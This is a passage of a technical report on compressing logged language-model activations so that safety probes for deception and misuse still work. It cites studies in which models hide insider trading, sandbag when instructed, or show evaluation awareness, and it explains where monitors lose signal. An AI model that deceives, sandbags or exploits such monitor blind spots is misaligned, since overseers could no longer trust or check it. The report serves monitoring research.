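A retrained probe can do better still. If all the activations lie exactly in a subspace of m dimensions, and m is no greater than k, a random R is almost certainly reversible on that subspace. The best linear probe retrained on the projected activations then separates the classes exactly as well as the best one on the original activations. Real activations also have some variance outside any such subspace, and projection mixes it into the stored coordinates.

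The table compares equal noise in all directions with noise concentrated in 100 "loud" directions, which contain 95% of the variance, spread evenly among them, while the other 8,092 contain the remaining 5%. The original separation is 6, d is 8,192 and k is 512 in every row. The figures come from the formulas above and assume normally distributed scores and enough labeled data to train the best possible probe.

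| Noise and signal | Frozen probe: d' | Recall at 0.1% FPR | Retrained probe: d' | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal noise in all directions | 1.46 | 5% | 1.50 | 6% |
| 100 loud directions, signal in one of them | 5.46 | 99% | 5.96 | 99.8% |
| 100 loud directions, signal in a quiet one | 0.34 | 0.3% | 1.35 | 4% |

Low effective rank helps a probe only if the signal lies in the high-variance directions. A low-variance direction can support an excellent probe on the original activations, because a small difference stands out against little noise, but projection mixes in noise from the high-variance directions. The frozen probe then does worse than it would if the noise were equal in all directions. A retrained probe can learn to ignore the high-variance directions, but this uses up 100 of its 512 dimensions, and it still recovers very little.

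Some concepts lie in high-variance directions. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), restricting a simple probe to the 64 directions of highest variance changed its AUROC by less than one percentage point. A developer can't assume that a future probe for a rare or subtle kind of misconduct would be affected as little.

### What classification theory guarantees

Theoretical results on when a linear classifier survives random projection agree with the table. They depend mainly on the margin γ, the distance from an activation to the classifier's boundary divided by the activation's length. In *An Algorithmic Theory of Learning* (1999), Arriaga and Vempala showed that two classes with a margin of at least γ stay separable, with about half the margin, after projection to a number of dimensions proportional to 1/γ² times a logarithmic factor. In *Kernels as Features* (2006),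 Balcan, Blum and Vempala gave a bound that does not depend on the number of examples. With probability 1 − δ, a projection to (1/γ²) ln(1/(εδ)) dimensions, up to a constant factor, leaves a linear classifier that gets all but a fraction ε of cases right.

If ε and δ are both 1% and the constant is ignored, that expression gives about 8,400 dimensions for typical activations in the equal-noise case, which is more than the activation has. It gives about 120 for a signal in one of the loud directions and more than 160,000 for a signal in a quiet direction. These theorems describe whether a good classifier exists after projection, but a developer with few labeled examples may fail to find it.

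Durrant and Kabán, in *Sharp Generalization Error Bounds for Randomly-projected Classifiers* (2013), bounded the chance that projection changes a frozen classifier's decision, without requiring a margin. If the boundary passes through the origin and θ is the angle between w and x, the chance is at most e^(−k cos²θ/2). For an activation of length 100 and a w of length 1, a score of 10 gives cos θ = 0.1, and with k = 1,024 the bound is 0.6%. A score of 3 gives a bound of 63%, though the normal approximation puts the actual chance near 17%. Projection therefore mostly affects cases near the boundary, where the score is small relative to the activation's length.

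### Why a cleverer encoder cannot preserve every distance

A developer who needs to preserve all distances among arbitrary points can gain little by replacing the random matrix R with another map. In *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is optimal for linear dimensionality reduction* (2014), Larsen and Nelson proved that for some sets of points, any linear map needs about as many dimensions as the lemma uses. In *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* (2016), they extended the result to all maps, including nonlinear ones such as neural networks, over nearly the full range of useful error tolerances.

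*The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (Jain, 2026) closed the remaining gap in August 2026. It proved that the number of dimensions needed in the worst case is, up to a constant factor, the smallest of d, n − 1 and ln(2 + ε²n)/ε². OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found the central construction. For a million points at ε = 0.1, the new formula replaces ln(n) = 13.8 with 9.2, a reduction of about a third if constant factors are ignored. A logging system can't easily use this reduction, because the construction adapts the matrix to a known set of points and the system has to fix R before the traffic arrives.

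Jain's theorem also gives the minimum number of bits any encoding needs to store n vectors of length at most 1 so that an analyst can recover every inner product within ε. This minimum is proportional to n ln(2 + ε²n)/ε², so halving the permitted error takes roughly four times the storage.

All these lower bounds apply to the hardest sets of points and require the log to preserve every pair. A probe needs only one direction, and real activations have structure that an encoder can learn. Methods fitted to data could therefore do much better than random projection, but no universal encoder can do so on every set of points.

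### Faster and sparser matrices

Projecting a token's activation with a Gaussian random matrix R takes k × d multiplications and about as many additions. Filling R with random signs instead removes the multiplications, apart from one final scaling, and gives nearly the same error.

Sparse matrices save more computation because most of their entries are zero. Dasgupta, Kumar and Sarlós (2010), in *A Sparse Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform*, built a matrix with about 1/ε non-zero entries per column, ignoring logarithmic factors, although the number of rows must grow as 1/ε². With ten non-zero entries in each of 8,192 columns, a projection takes about 82,000 additions. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) used a sparser matrix in practice, with a fraction 1/√d of its entries non-zero, or about one in 90 at d = 8,192.

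Sparse matrices can work poorly when a few coordinates of x are very large, because each coordinate affects only a few entries of the log and one huge value can swamp the other coordinates that share those entries. The fast Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform avoids this by first spreading each large value across all the coordinates. *The Fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform is Even Faster* (2022) describes the transform as a product of three matrices, PHD. D flips the sign of each coordinate at random. H, a Hadamard matrix, then mixes all the coordinates using a fixed pattern of plus and minus signs. Finally, P, a sparse random matrix, reduces the result to k numbers.

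In two dimensions, H turns (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71), so one large coordinate becomes two moderate ones. It would also turn (0.71, 0.71) back into (1, 0). D comes first because its random signs make it very unlikely that H receives a pattern it concentrates. The length has to be a power of two, so Beam's activations of 5,120 numbers would need padding with zeros to 8,192.

| Matrix | Operations per token (d = 8,192, k = 512) |
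|---|---|
| Dense, bell-curve entries | 4.2 million multiplications and 4.2 million additions |
| Dense, random signs | 4.2 million additions |
| Sparse, ten entries per column | About 82,000 additions |
| Sparse, a fraction 1/√d of entries | About 46,000 additions |
| Fast transform | 8,192 sign changes, 106,496 additions, and the cost of P |

The choice of projection matrix seems to make little difference to quality. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) projected training gradients to 4,096 dimensions with three types of matrix, and the accuracies were within about 0.7 percentage points of each other. For activation logs, the choice also makes little difference to the amount of computation, because even a dense matrix adds a negligible amount to the model's own and accelerators multiply dense matrices very efficiently. Fast and sparse projections are more useful for much longer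 vectors, such as gradients.

Making the rows of R perpendicular and equal in length raises the frozen probe's separation from 1.46 to 1.5 under equal noise. It does not help a retrained probe, because the rows still span the same kind of random subspace. The frozen probe gains more when k is a large fraction of d, and at k = d the error disappears.

### Tests on language-model activations

There is little direct evidence on how random projection affects safety probes. No published study appears to compare the same deception or misuse probe on full and randomly projected activations, and the closest experiments each omit part of that comparison.

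*LOCKR* (Zhao, Yu and Zhao, 2026) used something close to a compressed activation log to try to detect when a diffusion language model had settled early on a wrong answer to a math problem. These models write by repeatedly revising a whole draft. For each answer, the study took 256 activations from four layers and four stages of revision, and reduced each to 128 numbers with a fixed matrix of random signs. The detector did not use the full activations.

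The retrained detector reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.84 across five combinations of model and dataset, while the better of two classifiers using 18 visible statistics, such as the model's confidence, reached 0.56 to 0.65. Zhao and colleagues had matched right and wrong answers on those statistics, so the visible signal was weak by design. The result shows that a retrained detector can find a useful signal in 128 random dimensions, but without a comparison to a detector on full activations, we can't tell how much signal the projection lost. The detector was also a recurrent neural network that combined all 256 vectors, so its performance is weak evidence of how well a linear probe on a single token would work.

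At the other extreme, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) in effect tested k = 1. It trained probes to tell whether a model was processing a safety test or an ordinary conversation and, as a control, scored the same texts along random directions. The trained probes reached AUROCs of 0.7 or more, while the random directions averaged near 0.5 at every layer of all six models. That average is weak evidence on its own, because a random direction is as likely to rank the two classes backwards as forwards, but the results also varied little between draws. Projecting each token onto a single random direction evidently keeps almost none of this signal, as the theory predicts.

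*HARP* (2025) tested a moderate number of dimensions on hallucination detection. The method projects hidden states onto a chosen subspace, and replacing the chosen directions with a random selection from the same basis made detection significantly worse. Both versions are compressed, so the result supports choosing directions from data but does not measure the loss relative to the original hidden states. Picking basis directions at random is also riskier than mixing all of them, as R does, because it can completely discard a signal concentrated in a few directions.

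Two studies of deleted directions suggest that the signals probes use are often redundant. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removed ten directions associated with the language a model was using. Frozen probes for language then fell to between 24% and 36% accuracy in three of four models, but retrained probes stayed above 99.7% in every setting. Removing ten random directions did no harm. *Refit the Probe* (2026) deleted 256 random directions in a small model with 768-dimensional activations and found a relative drop of 0.024 on a parity task, but 0.418 on a bracket-matching task.

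This kind of redundancy favors retraining. But both experiments kept most of the activation, whereas projecting 8,192 numbers to 512 discards 7,680 dimensions. Identifying a language is also far easier than detecting deception, so language probes can probably lose some separation between classes and still work.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of randomly projected activations, though it uses them to check whether a company is serving the model version it advertised, rather than for monitoring. The company stores a short random projection of each token's activation, using a matrix with orthogonal rows. A verifier later runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model, projects the activations the same way, and measures the distance between the two projections.

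The method needed only two output tokens to detect, with an AUROC above 0.999, a model whose weights had been secretly rounded to 4 bits. In a harder case, with a subtler change and different chips on the two sides, it reached an AUROC near 0.999 at 7.25 bytes per token, while an earlier method needed 32 bytes.

This success does not carry over to probes. Karvonen and colleagues compare two activations for the same token, so the content of the text cancels out. Their signal is the distance between the activations, which random projection approximately preserves by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. A probe compares activations from different texts, so differences in content remain in the score as noise. The method could still be useful for replay, since a few projected numbers per token would let a developer check that recomputed activations match the originals.

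### Evidence from other tasks

Researchers have also used random projection to save memory during training. A model in training normally stores each layer's inputs until it has calculated the weight updates. *CompAct* (Shamshoum, Hodos and colleagues, 2024) instead stored a random projection of those inputs, at a half, a quarter or an eighth of their length. The model still computed its outputs from the full activations, so the compression affected only the weight updates.

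The loss in quality was modest in small models and grew with model size. Compressing activations to an eighth of their length raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 7% in a model with 60 million parameters and by 24% in one with a billion. Replacing the dense matrix with Dasgupta and colleagues' sparse one gave comparable results. Shamshoum and colleagues also drew a new matrix regularly, every 50 steps in most runs, and found that changing it too rarely slowed learning. Redrawing the matrix during training spreads the errors over many matrices, which is impossible for a log with a fixed R. Perplexity is also a poor substitute for a probe's score, because it measures the combined effect of millions of small updates.

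Experiments on text embeddings, which are single vectors that summarize whole texts, are a closer match to a retrained probe. In *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026) trained classifiers on shortened embeddings for five tasks, including toxic comment detection. For a model with 3,584-number embeddings, keeping only the first few coordinates did little damage to average classification accuracy until about eight remained. Document retrieval needed many more coordinates, and its performance already suffered at 1,024. The paper also cites work by Takeshita and others in which deleting a random half of the coordinates did little harm to either classification or retrieval. However, developers train embedding models to make such distinctions easy, and activations from the middle of a language model have had no comparable training.

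The number of dimensions needed varies even more across vision tasks. In *Training-Free Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection in 3D Brain MRI with 2D Foundation Models* (2026), projecting 1,024-dimensional features to about 50 dimensions was enough for stable results, but ten or fewer gave poor ones. The method suits random projection because it finds abnormal tissue by comparing distances. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) used image features to predict brain activity, and in one model the projected features matched the full ones only at about 30,000 to 50,000 dimensions. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) found that deleting random directions from image embeddings usually reduced classification accuracy, while deleting the same number of directions chosen as noise had no effect.

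For part of its analysis, one of these vision studies, *Extremely coarse learning objectives*, used projected features only to decide which layer of a model to examine, and then extracted that layer again at full size for the final measurement. A developer could use a projected log with similar caution, to select suspicious texts and replay only those. The selection stage would need enough recall to avoid missing harmful texts, but it could tolerate a higher false positive rate than a final verdict could.

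## Projection onto directions learned from data

A developer with a sample of traffic can measure how activations vary and choose which directions to store, instead of using a random matrix. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which activations vary most, while supervised projection keeps the directions that existing probes use. Both can lose much less information than random projection at the same size if they keep the directions that a later probe needs.

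### Principal component analysis step by step

The developer computes the mean activation μ over the sample and subtracts it from every activation, then computes the covariance matrix Σ, a d × d table of how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. The eigenvectors of Σ, ordered from highest variance to lowest, are the principal components. Each is the direction of highest variance among all directions perpendicular to the ones before it. The first k become the columns of a matrix V, and the log stores z = Vᵀ(x − μ), a vector of k numbers.

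Suppose a sample contains four activations with two numbers each: (0, 1), (1, 0), (4, 5) and (5, 4). Their mean is (2.5, 2.5). The first principal component points along (1, 1) and has a variance of 8, and the second points along (1, −1) and has a variance of 0.5. Keeping only the first preserves 94% of the variance. The log then stores (5, 4) as the single number 2.83, from which an analyst can reconstruct (4.5, 4.5). A probe with weights (1, 1) gives 9 for both the original and the reconstruction. A probe with weights (1, −1) gives 1 for the original but 0 for the reconstruction, and it also gives 0 for the reconstructions of all the other activations.

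The frozen probe's score on the log is (Vᵀw)·z + w·μ + b. The error comes only from the part of w outside the span of the stored directions, so projection doesn't change the score if w lies entirely within that span.

Fitting the basis takes little compute. With 8,192 numbers per activation, adding one token to the covariance matrix takes about 134 million operations, so a million tokens take less than a second of arithmetic on the accelerator used in the cost estimates. Storing V for 512 components takes 8.4 megabytes, and applying it takes as much compute as applying a dense random matrix of the same size. Unlike a random matrix, V can't be regenerated from a seed, so a developer who loses it can no longer interpret the log.

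Sakr and Khailany (2024) proved in *ESPACE* that the leading eigenvectors give the smallest mean squared error of any projection to k dimensions. They skipped subtracting the mean to save computation, so their matrix holds average products of coordinates instead of covariances. Because a few very long activations can dominate that average, they also derived a version that scales every activation to the same length during fitting. They used the method to shrink models by projecting the input of each large matrix multiplication. Compressing a 22-billion-parameter GPT-3 model by about half raised its perplexity by only 0.18. However, developers can retrain the weights around the projection, so the result is closer to a retrained probe than to a frozen one.

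### Measurements of effective rank

Published figures for the effective rank of residual-stream activations range from 1 to about 90% of the width d. Much of the disagreement comes from using different definitions. The participation ratio is (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. It equals 1 when one direction has all the variance and d when all directions share it equally. Another measure counts the components needed to reach 90% of the variance. A third takes each component's share pᵢ of the summed standard deviations and computes exp(−Σpᵢ ln pᵢ). Standard deviations fall more slowly than variances from one component to the next, so this entropy-based measure gives low-variance directions much more weight.

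In the earlier example, 100 high-variance directions contain 95% of the variance in an 8,192-dimensional space. The participation ratio is 111, capturing 90% of the variance takes 95 components, and the entropy-based rank is about 3,600.

In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) applied the entropy-based measure to ten million activations at a time. The residual stream in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B had an effective rank of around 90% of its width, compared with about 60% for the outputs of attention blocks. Results were similar in other model families. Attention outputs might therefore compress better than the residual stream, but a probe would have to work on those outputs.

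Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, used the other two measures. These are the results for the final layer of six models.

| Model | Numbers per activation | Participation ratio | Components for 90% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 1.4 | 2 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | 1.17 | 1 |
| Pythia-70m | 512 | 113 | 309 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 23 | 335 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1,024 | 31 | 456 |
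| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 19 | 723 |

In the largest of these models, logging 512 components would miss more than 10% of the variance in the final layer, while a single component captures 99% of the variance in the middle layer.

Such extreme concentration usually comes from massive activations, which are huge values in a few coordinates, often at the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. Leaving out the first token reduced its share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7%. A developer who chose k by the common rule of keeping 99% of the variance would store one number per token for Qwen2.5-7B and lose nearly everything that distinguishes one text from another.

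Variance is safer to measure after excluding the first token and any dominant component. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) limited the effect of outliers by scaling every activation to the same length. In models with about 5,000 numbers per activation, 30 components then accounted for 40% to 90% of the variance. The prompts were all short worked examples of a task, but live traffic is probably more varied.

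### A rare behavior in a low-variance direction

Suppose activations vary independently along two directions, A and B, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. One text in 10,000 is harmful, and harmful texts average 2 higher on A and 4 higher on B. These differences are 0.2 and 4 standard deviations, and the best linear probe combines them into a separation of √(0.2² + 4²), or about 4. The probe's AUROC is 0.998, and its recall is 95% at a 1% false positive rate.

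If the log has room for only one number, PCA stores A, which has 99% of the variance. The separation falls to 0.2, the AUROC to 0.56 and the recall to less than 2%. A random projection might instead store an equal mix of A and B, which would give a separation of 0.6, still poor but three times as large.

PCA misses B because harmful texts add only 0.0001 × 4², or 0.0016, to B's variance of 1. Even if half of the sample were harmful, B's variance would rise only to 5, compared with 101 for A, so adding labeled misconduct to the fitting data would not help the probe. For independent directions, the earlier formula for the best linear probe's squared separation becomes the sum of Δᵢ²/λᵢ, where λᵢ is the within-class variance along direction i. PCA favors directions with a large λᵢ, but for a given Δᵢ, a larger λᵢ means that the direction adds less to the separation.

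Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before PCA would give A and B equal variance. This works here because the high-variance direction is a single coordinate, as is roughly true of massive activations. It would do little to reduce the influence of a high-variance direction spread over thousands of coordinates.

Some real signals lie in directions with little variance. *Fresh in memory* (2025) trained a model on two sets of data in turn and found that a linear probe could tell from its activations which set a test item belonged to. The two groups overlapped completely on the first two principal components. The first ten components together held less than 30% of the variance, so a log of several hundred components might still have kept the signal. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that directions separating true statements from false ones held between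 0.49% and 29.3% of the total variance, depending on the task. An average direction in a model with 4,096 numbers per activation holds 0.024%, so even the smallest of these shares would be well above average. But each figure comes from activations on the task itself, where the contrast between true and false adds to the variance, and the shares could be much smaller in ordinary traffic.

Performance also depends on the type of probe. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) compared probes on questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. A probe that used only the difference between the class means had an AUROC of 0.87. One that also partly corrected for the variance in each direction, and could therefore use low-variance directions, reached 0.93.

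*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* found that keeping only 64 components had a small effect, but this is weaker evidence for PCA than it seems because the comparison used difference-of-means probes, which make little use of low-variance directions. The study then applied the same 64-component limit to other linear classifiers. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that the best probe accuracy stayed within five percentage points as the number of components varied from 4 to 64. The later components therefore added little, but the study did not test more than 64 components or a probe on the full activations.

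PCA looks far worse in tests on language models themselves. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) projected the activations in six blocks of GPT-2 onto their leading components. Keeping 64 of 768 dimensions preserved about 99% of the variance but raised perplexity from 47 to 524. Quemy found that all six models in the table needed 70% to 90% of the width to stay within 5% of their normal perplexity. But predicting every possible next word is much harder than giving one score. In GPT-2, Quemy estimated the model's uncertainty about the next word fairly well from six fitted coordinates. These experiments show that variance is a poor guide to what matters, but a typical probe needs far fewer dimensions than the perplexity results suggest.

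### Deception probes on 100 components

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) report the closest test on a safety probe. They wanted probes that work on new kinds of deception and did not study storage, but their method produces what a PCA log would contain.

The study used activations from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over each response. The training data came from role-play scenarios in which the model had an opportunity to lie. Removing responses that GPT-4o had labeled ambiguous left 172 deceptive and 59 honest examples. The researchers standardized each coordinate, fitted PCA to these 231 activations and kept the top 100 components. The test data covered three other situations. In Insider Trading Report, the model acts as a trader and may hide its use of inside information. In Insider Trading Confirm, it has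 already hidden that use and has to answer a direct question about it. In Sandbagging, it is instructed to underperform on some tasks.

| AUROC on the test situation | Insider Trading Report | Insider Trading Confirm | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, full activations | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
| Trained on the test situation, 100 role-play components | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.869 |

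The 100 components therefore retained a strong deception signal in all three situations, even though Yoo and Skapars had fitted them to role-play alone. The role-play probe did worse because the direction it learned did not generalize.

They then searched for a better subset of the 100 components. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved a role-play probe's AUROC on the test situation, and stopped when no addition improved it by more than 0.001. They selected an average of 15, 8 and 14 components. Probes restricted to these components performed nearly as well as probes trained on the test situations, with AUROCs of 0.929 on Insider Trading Report and 0.832 on Sandbagging. Taking the same number of highest-variance components worked as well only on Insider Trading Confirm, where the original probe already transferred reasonably well.

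Many of the useful components ranked low by variance. When Yoo and Skapars ran the search on all of the Insider Trading Report data, it chose 13 components, eight of which ranked below the top 50. A log limited to the top 50 would have omitted those eight before anyone knew they were useful.

The probe weights were always fitted to role-play data, but the search used labels from the test situations to choose the components. Yoo and Skapars scored each probe on examples the search had not used, but they still treat the results as an upper bound because a developer facing a new kind of deception would not have such labels. They also tried selecting components without these labels. A language model read the examples at the two extremes of each component and judged whether the contrast would generalize. This method picked 19 components and raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on Insider Trading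 Report, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on Sandbagging.

The most important gap for activation logs is that the study did not compare probes trained on the test situations with 100 components against probes trained on them with full activations, so the loss from PCA is unknown. The basis came from conversations about lying rather than ordinary traffic. Because 231 examples can define at most 230 components, the top 100 captured a large share of the sample's variation. Averaging over a response removes much of the token-level variation that a real log would have to store. The study covers one model, one layer and one training set, and reports AUROC but not recall at low false positive rates.

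### Keeping the directions of known probes

Storing the scores of known linear probes also preserves the score of any later probe that is a weighted sum of those probes. For example, the activation (2, 0, 2) scores 3 on the probe (1, −2, 0.5) and 0 on the probe (0, 1, 0). A later probe, (1, 0, 0.5), equals the first plus twice the second, so its score is 3 + 2 × 0 = 3, the same as the score computed from the full activation.

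The probes in a large collection are likely to overlap. To store the scores of 200 probes as 60 numbers, the developer can scale each probe's scores to equal variance and run PCA on the scores rather than the activation. This gives the smallest total squared error in the scaled scores for 60 stored values. Sakr and Khailany derive a similar projection for language models, minimizing error in the output of the next matrix multiplication rather than in the activation.

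A projection designed for one use can be worse than PCA for another. Quemy chose directions in GPT-2 by how strongly they affect the output layer, which converts the last activation into word predictions. These directions beat PCA at the final layer. In the middle of the model, where later blocks process the activation before it reaches the output layer, projecting onto 64 dimensions gave a perplexity of 264 with these directions, compared with 130 with PCA.

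Yoo and Skapars found a similar problem within a single concept. Selecting the components with the largest weights in the role-play probe did not improve its transfer to other kinds of deception. A log designed for today's deception probe could therefore lose the directions that a better deception probe would need. There is even less reason to expect it to keep the directions needed to detect an unrelated kind of misconduct.

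### Learned directions plus a random remainder

A log can also combine the two approaches. It stores the activation's exact coordinates along m learned directions and uses its other k − m numbers for a random projection of the remainder, the part of the activation outside those directions. The frozen score is then exact for the learned part and approximate for the remainder. The directions in which activations are largest add no noise to this approximation, because the remainder excludes them.

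The table shows the results of each method on the example with 100 loud directions, 512 stored numbers and an original separation of 6. Each cell gives the separation for a frozen probe, then for the best retrained probe. The figures follow from the formulas for random projection and use the same assumptions.

| What the log stores | Signal in a loud direction | Signal in a quiet direction |
|---|---|---|
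| 512 random projections | 5.46 / 5.96 | 0.34 / 1.35 |
| 512 principal components | 6 / 6 | 0 / 0 (95% chance) or 6 / 6 (5%) |
| Known probes, including this one | 6 / 6 | 6 / 6 |
| Known probes, all perpendicular to this one | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 100 principal components and 412 random projections | 6 / 6 | 1.32 / 1.35 |

PCA works well if the signal lies in the directions where activations vary most, and supervised projection works well if someone has already looked for that signal. Random projection favors no direction, so it keeps some of every signal. The hybrid of PCA and random projection matches PCA on signals in high-variance directions. For a signal in low-variance directions, it makes a frozen probe about four times as good as under random projection alone, but it barely helps a retrained probe. A separation of 1.35 is still far too low for monitoring at a 0.1% false positive rate.

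No published study appears to have tested a hybrid activation log. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) combined a PCA subspace with a residual component, but used them to change how readily a model agrees with users. It describes the residual as essential because the PCA directions mixed the relevant signal with noise. Delisle and Tan removed the first principal component before compressing activations with a sparse autoencoder, then added it back to the reconstruction. In the models most affected by massive activations, substituting these reconstructions damaged the model's predictions up to 44% less than substituting those from the standard method. Both results make it plausible that treating a few dominant directions separately helps, though neither study measured a monitor's score.

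### When the basis goes out of date

A basis fitted to one model may not suit its successor. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) measured the principal angles between the leading activation directions of separately fine-tuned translation models. The cosines of these angles are the singular values of VₐᵀV_b, where Vₐ and V_b are the two models' bases. An angle of zero means a shared direction, and 90 degrees means no overlap. The directions diverged substantially in the upper layers, even though the models used largely the same neurons.

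The evidence on safety monitoring comes from probes rather than PCA bases. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors, but AUROC on the main test set changed by −0.011 to +0.027. In the successors trained on another model's reasoning, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts, more than the 82% to 86% that the rotation alone would predict.

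*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found that storing the model's weights with fewer bits rarely harmed a frozen probe, but after LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, the AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that probes deteriorated after the model was fine-tuned, but not to a comparable degree after it was quantized. Duan's probes for personal information were the most fragile, and Duan suggests that such signals may lie in low-variance directions that fine-tuning easily disturbs. If so, PCA would also harm these probes before most others.

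Most of the damage was reversible. In a sample of 42 cases, retraining recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. In a separate test, a linear map from new activations to old ones, fitted without labels, repaired all 111 damaged cases. Both repairs used full activations. Neither could recover a signal if a logging system had projected the new model's activations onto an old basis and dropped the direction into which the signal had moved.

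The developer should fit a new basis for each model version before logging starts. Fitting needs only unlabeled text. Each record must identify its basis, because the same position in two logs may refer to different directions. For logs from a single model, it also helps to keep a probe's weights at full length, so that the developer can project them onto whichever basis a record uses. A probe trained on one set of stored components works only with that set.

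A learned projection can work less well when traffic changes, even if the model stays the same. Quemy fitted a linear projection of GPT-2's activations to one collection of Wikipedia articles and applied it to another. Perplexity rose from 236 to 316, while a nonlinear compressor kept its original quality. Alpman and Altun restricted probes to the leading directions of activations from 600 generic sentences before transferring them between models. This raised the AUROC by 0.066 on one task but lowered it by 0.091 and 0.121 on two others. The change of model complicates the comparison, but the mixed results suggest that it is risky to fit a basis to a small sample of unrelated text.

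A developer can check whether the basis still fits by storing just one more number per token, the squared length of the part of the activation that the basis leaves out. If the average of this number rises, the traffic or the model has probably changed, and the developer can refit the basis on a recent sample of full activations. The check would miss a rare behavior that shifts activations along one low-variance direction. With 7,680 discarded directions of variance 1, a shift of 6 along one of them adds 36 to the squared length, which already varies between tokens with a standard deviation of about 124.

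## Quantization

Quantization rounds each coordinate of an activation to one of a small set of values, which take fewer bits to store. It keeps every coordinate, whereas projection shortens the activation by discarding directions. An activation of 8,192 numbers takes 16,384 bytes at 16 bits per number, 4,096 bytes at 4 bits and 1,024 bytes at 1 bit. In theory, many probes should still work after even coarse rounding, as long as the few coordinates that are far larger than the rest are handled separately.

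### The error that rounding adds to a score

With b bits, uniform rounding replaces each coordinate with the nearest of 2ᵇ evenly spaced values. If the coordinates lie between −4 and 4, the step s between neighboring values is 8/255 ≈ 0.031 at 8 bits and 8/15 ≈ 0.53 at 4 bits.

The rounding error e of one coordinate lies between −s/2 and s/2. If every error in that interval is equally likely, the mean error is zero and its variance is s²/12, so its standard deviation is about 0.29s. A linear probe's score changes by w·e, the sum of each coordinate's error times its weight. If the errors are independent, the change has a variance of

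|w|²s²/12.

The typical error given by this formula does not depend on the number of coordinates. For a w of length 1, it is 0.29s whether the activation has ten coordinates or 8,192. If every coordinate's error were at its maximum and shifted the score in the same direction, the score of an 8,192-coordinate activation could change by 45s, but independent errors mostly cancel.

For a w of length 1, the ratio of error variance to score variance is therefore r = s²/(12V), where s is the quantization step and V is the variance of the original score within a class. With V = 1 and the 4-bit step of 0.53, r is 0.024, and a separation of 3 falls only to 2.97. At 8 bits the loss is negligible.

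A signal can survive even when it shifts each coordinate by less than the rounding step. Suppose harmful texts raise each of 4,096 coordinates by 0.1, and a probe weights them all equally at 1/64. The score rises by 6.4. Rounding with a step of 1, ten times the shift in each coordinate, adds an error of only 0.29 to the score.

### When the errors do not cancel

The cancellation requires the coordinates to vary enough to fall on both sides of a rounding boundary. If all 4,096 coordinates in that example lie between −0.3 and 0.3, they round to zero with or without the shift of 0.1, and the probe's signal disappears.

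Dithering makes the rounding error independent of the activation. Before rounding each coordinate to a multiple of the step size s, the logging system adds a pseudo-random number between −s/2 and s/2. The analyst regenerates the same numbers from a seed and subtracts them afterward, which leaves an error with a variance of exactly s²/12.

Dithering also helps a probe that averages over the tokens of a text. Without dithering, similar activations round in similar ways, so tokens share part of their error, and averaging cannot remove that part. A fixed projection matrix also produces shared error. Dithering needs only one random number per coordinate.

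Quantization can also introduce a constant error if the software cuts off the low-order bits instead of rounding. Each coordinate is then s/2 too low on average, so a threshold chosen on the original activations becomes wrong.

### One huge coordinate

Suppose one coordinate of an activation is 1,000 and the other 4,095 are near 1. A single 8-bit scale for the whole vector must cover −1,000 to 1,000, so its step is about 8. The small coordinates all round to zero, so a probe that depends on them receives the same input for every text.

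A random rotation can preserve them at 8 bits. The logging system multiplies x by Π, a random square matrix that changes a vector's direction but not its length. Rotation also keeps inner products the same, so a probe with weights Πw gives Πx the same score that w gives x. The vector's length is about 1,002, and rotation spreads it over all 4,096 coordinates, which then have a typical size of 1,002/64, or about 16. The largest is around 60, so the scale only has to cover −60 to 60. The step is then about 0.5, and the typical error is 0.14. Rotating back leaves an error of the same size in the original coordinates.

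Rotation alone is not enough at 4 bits. A range of 120 is divided into 15 steps of 8, so the typical error is 2.3, more than twice the size of the small coordinates. If the probe's score has a variance of 1 within each class, this error reduces the separation between classes from 3 within-class standard deviations to 1.2.

The log should therefore store the outlier separately. Its position takes 12 bits and its value takes 16, which adds less than 4 bytes to a 2,048-byte record. After rotation, the remaining coordinates have a typical size of 1 and lie mostly between −4 and 4. The error at 4 bits falls to 0.15, and the separation recovers to 2.97.

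### How large the outliers are in real models

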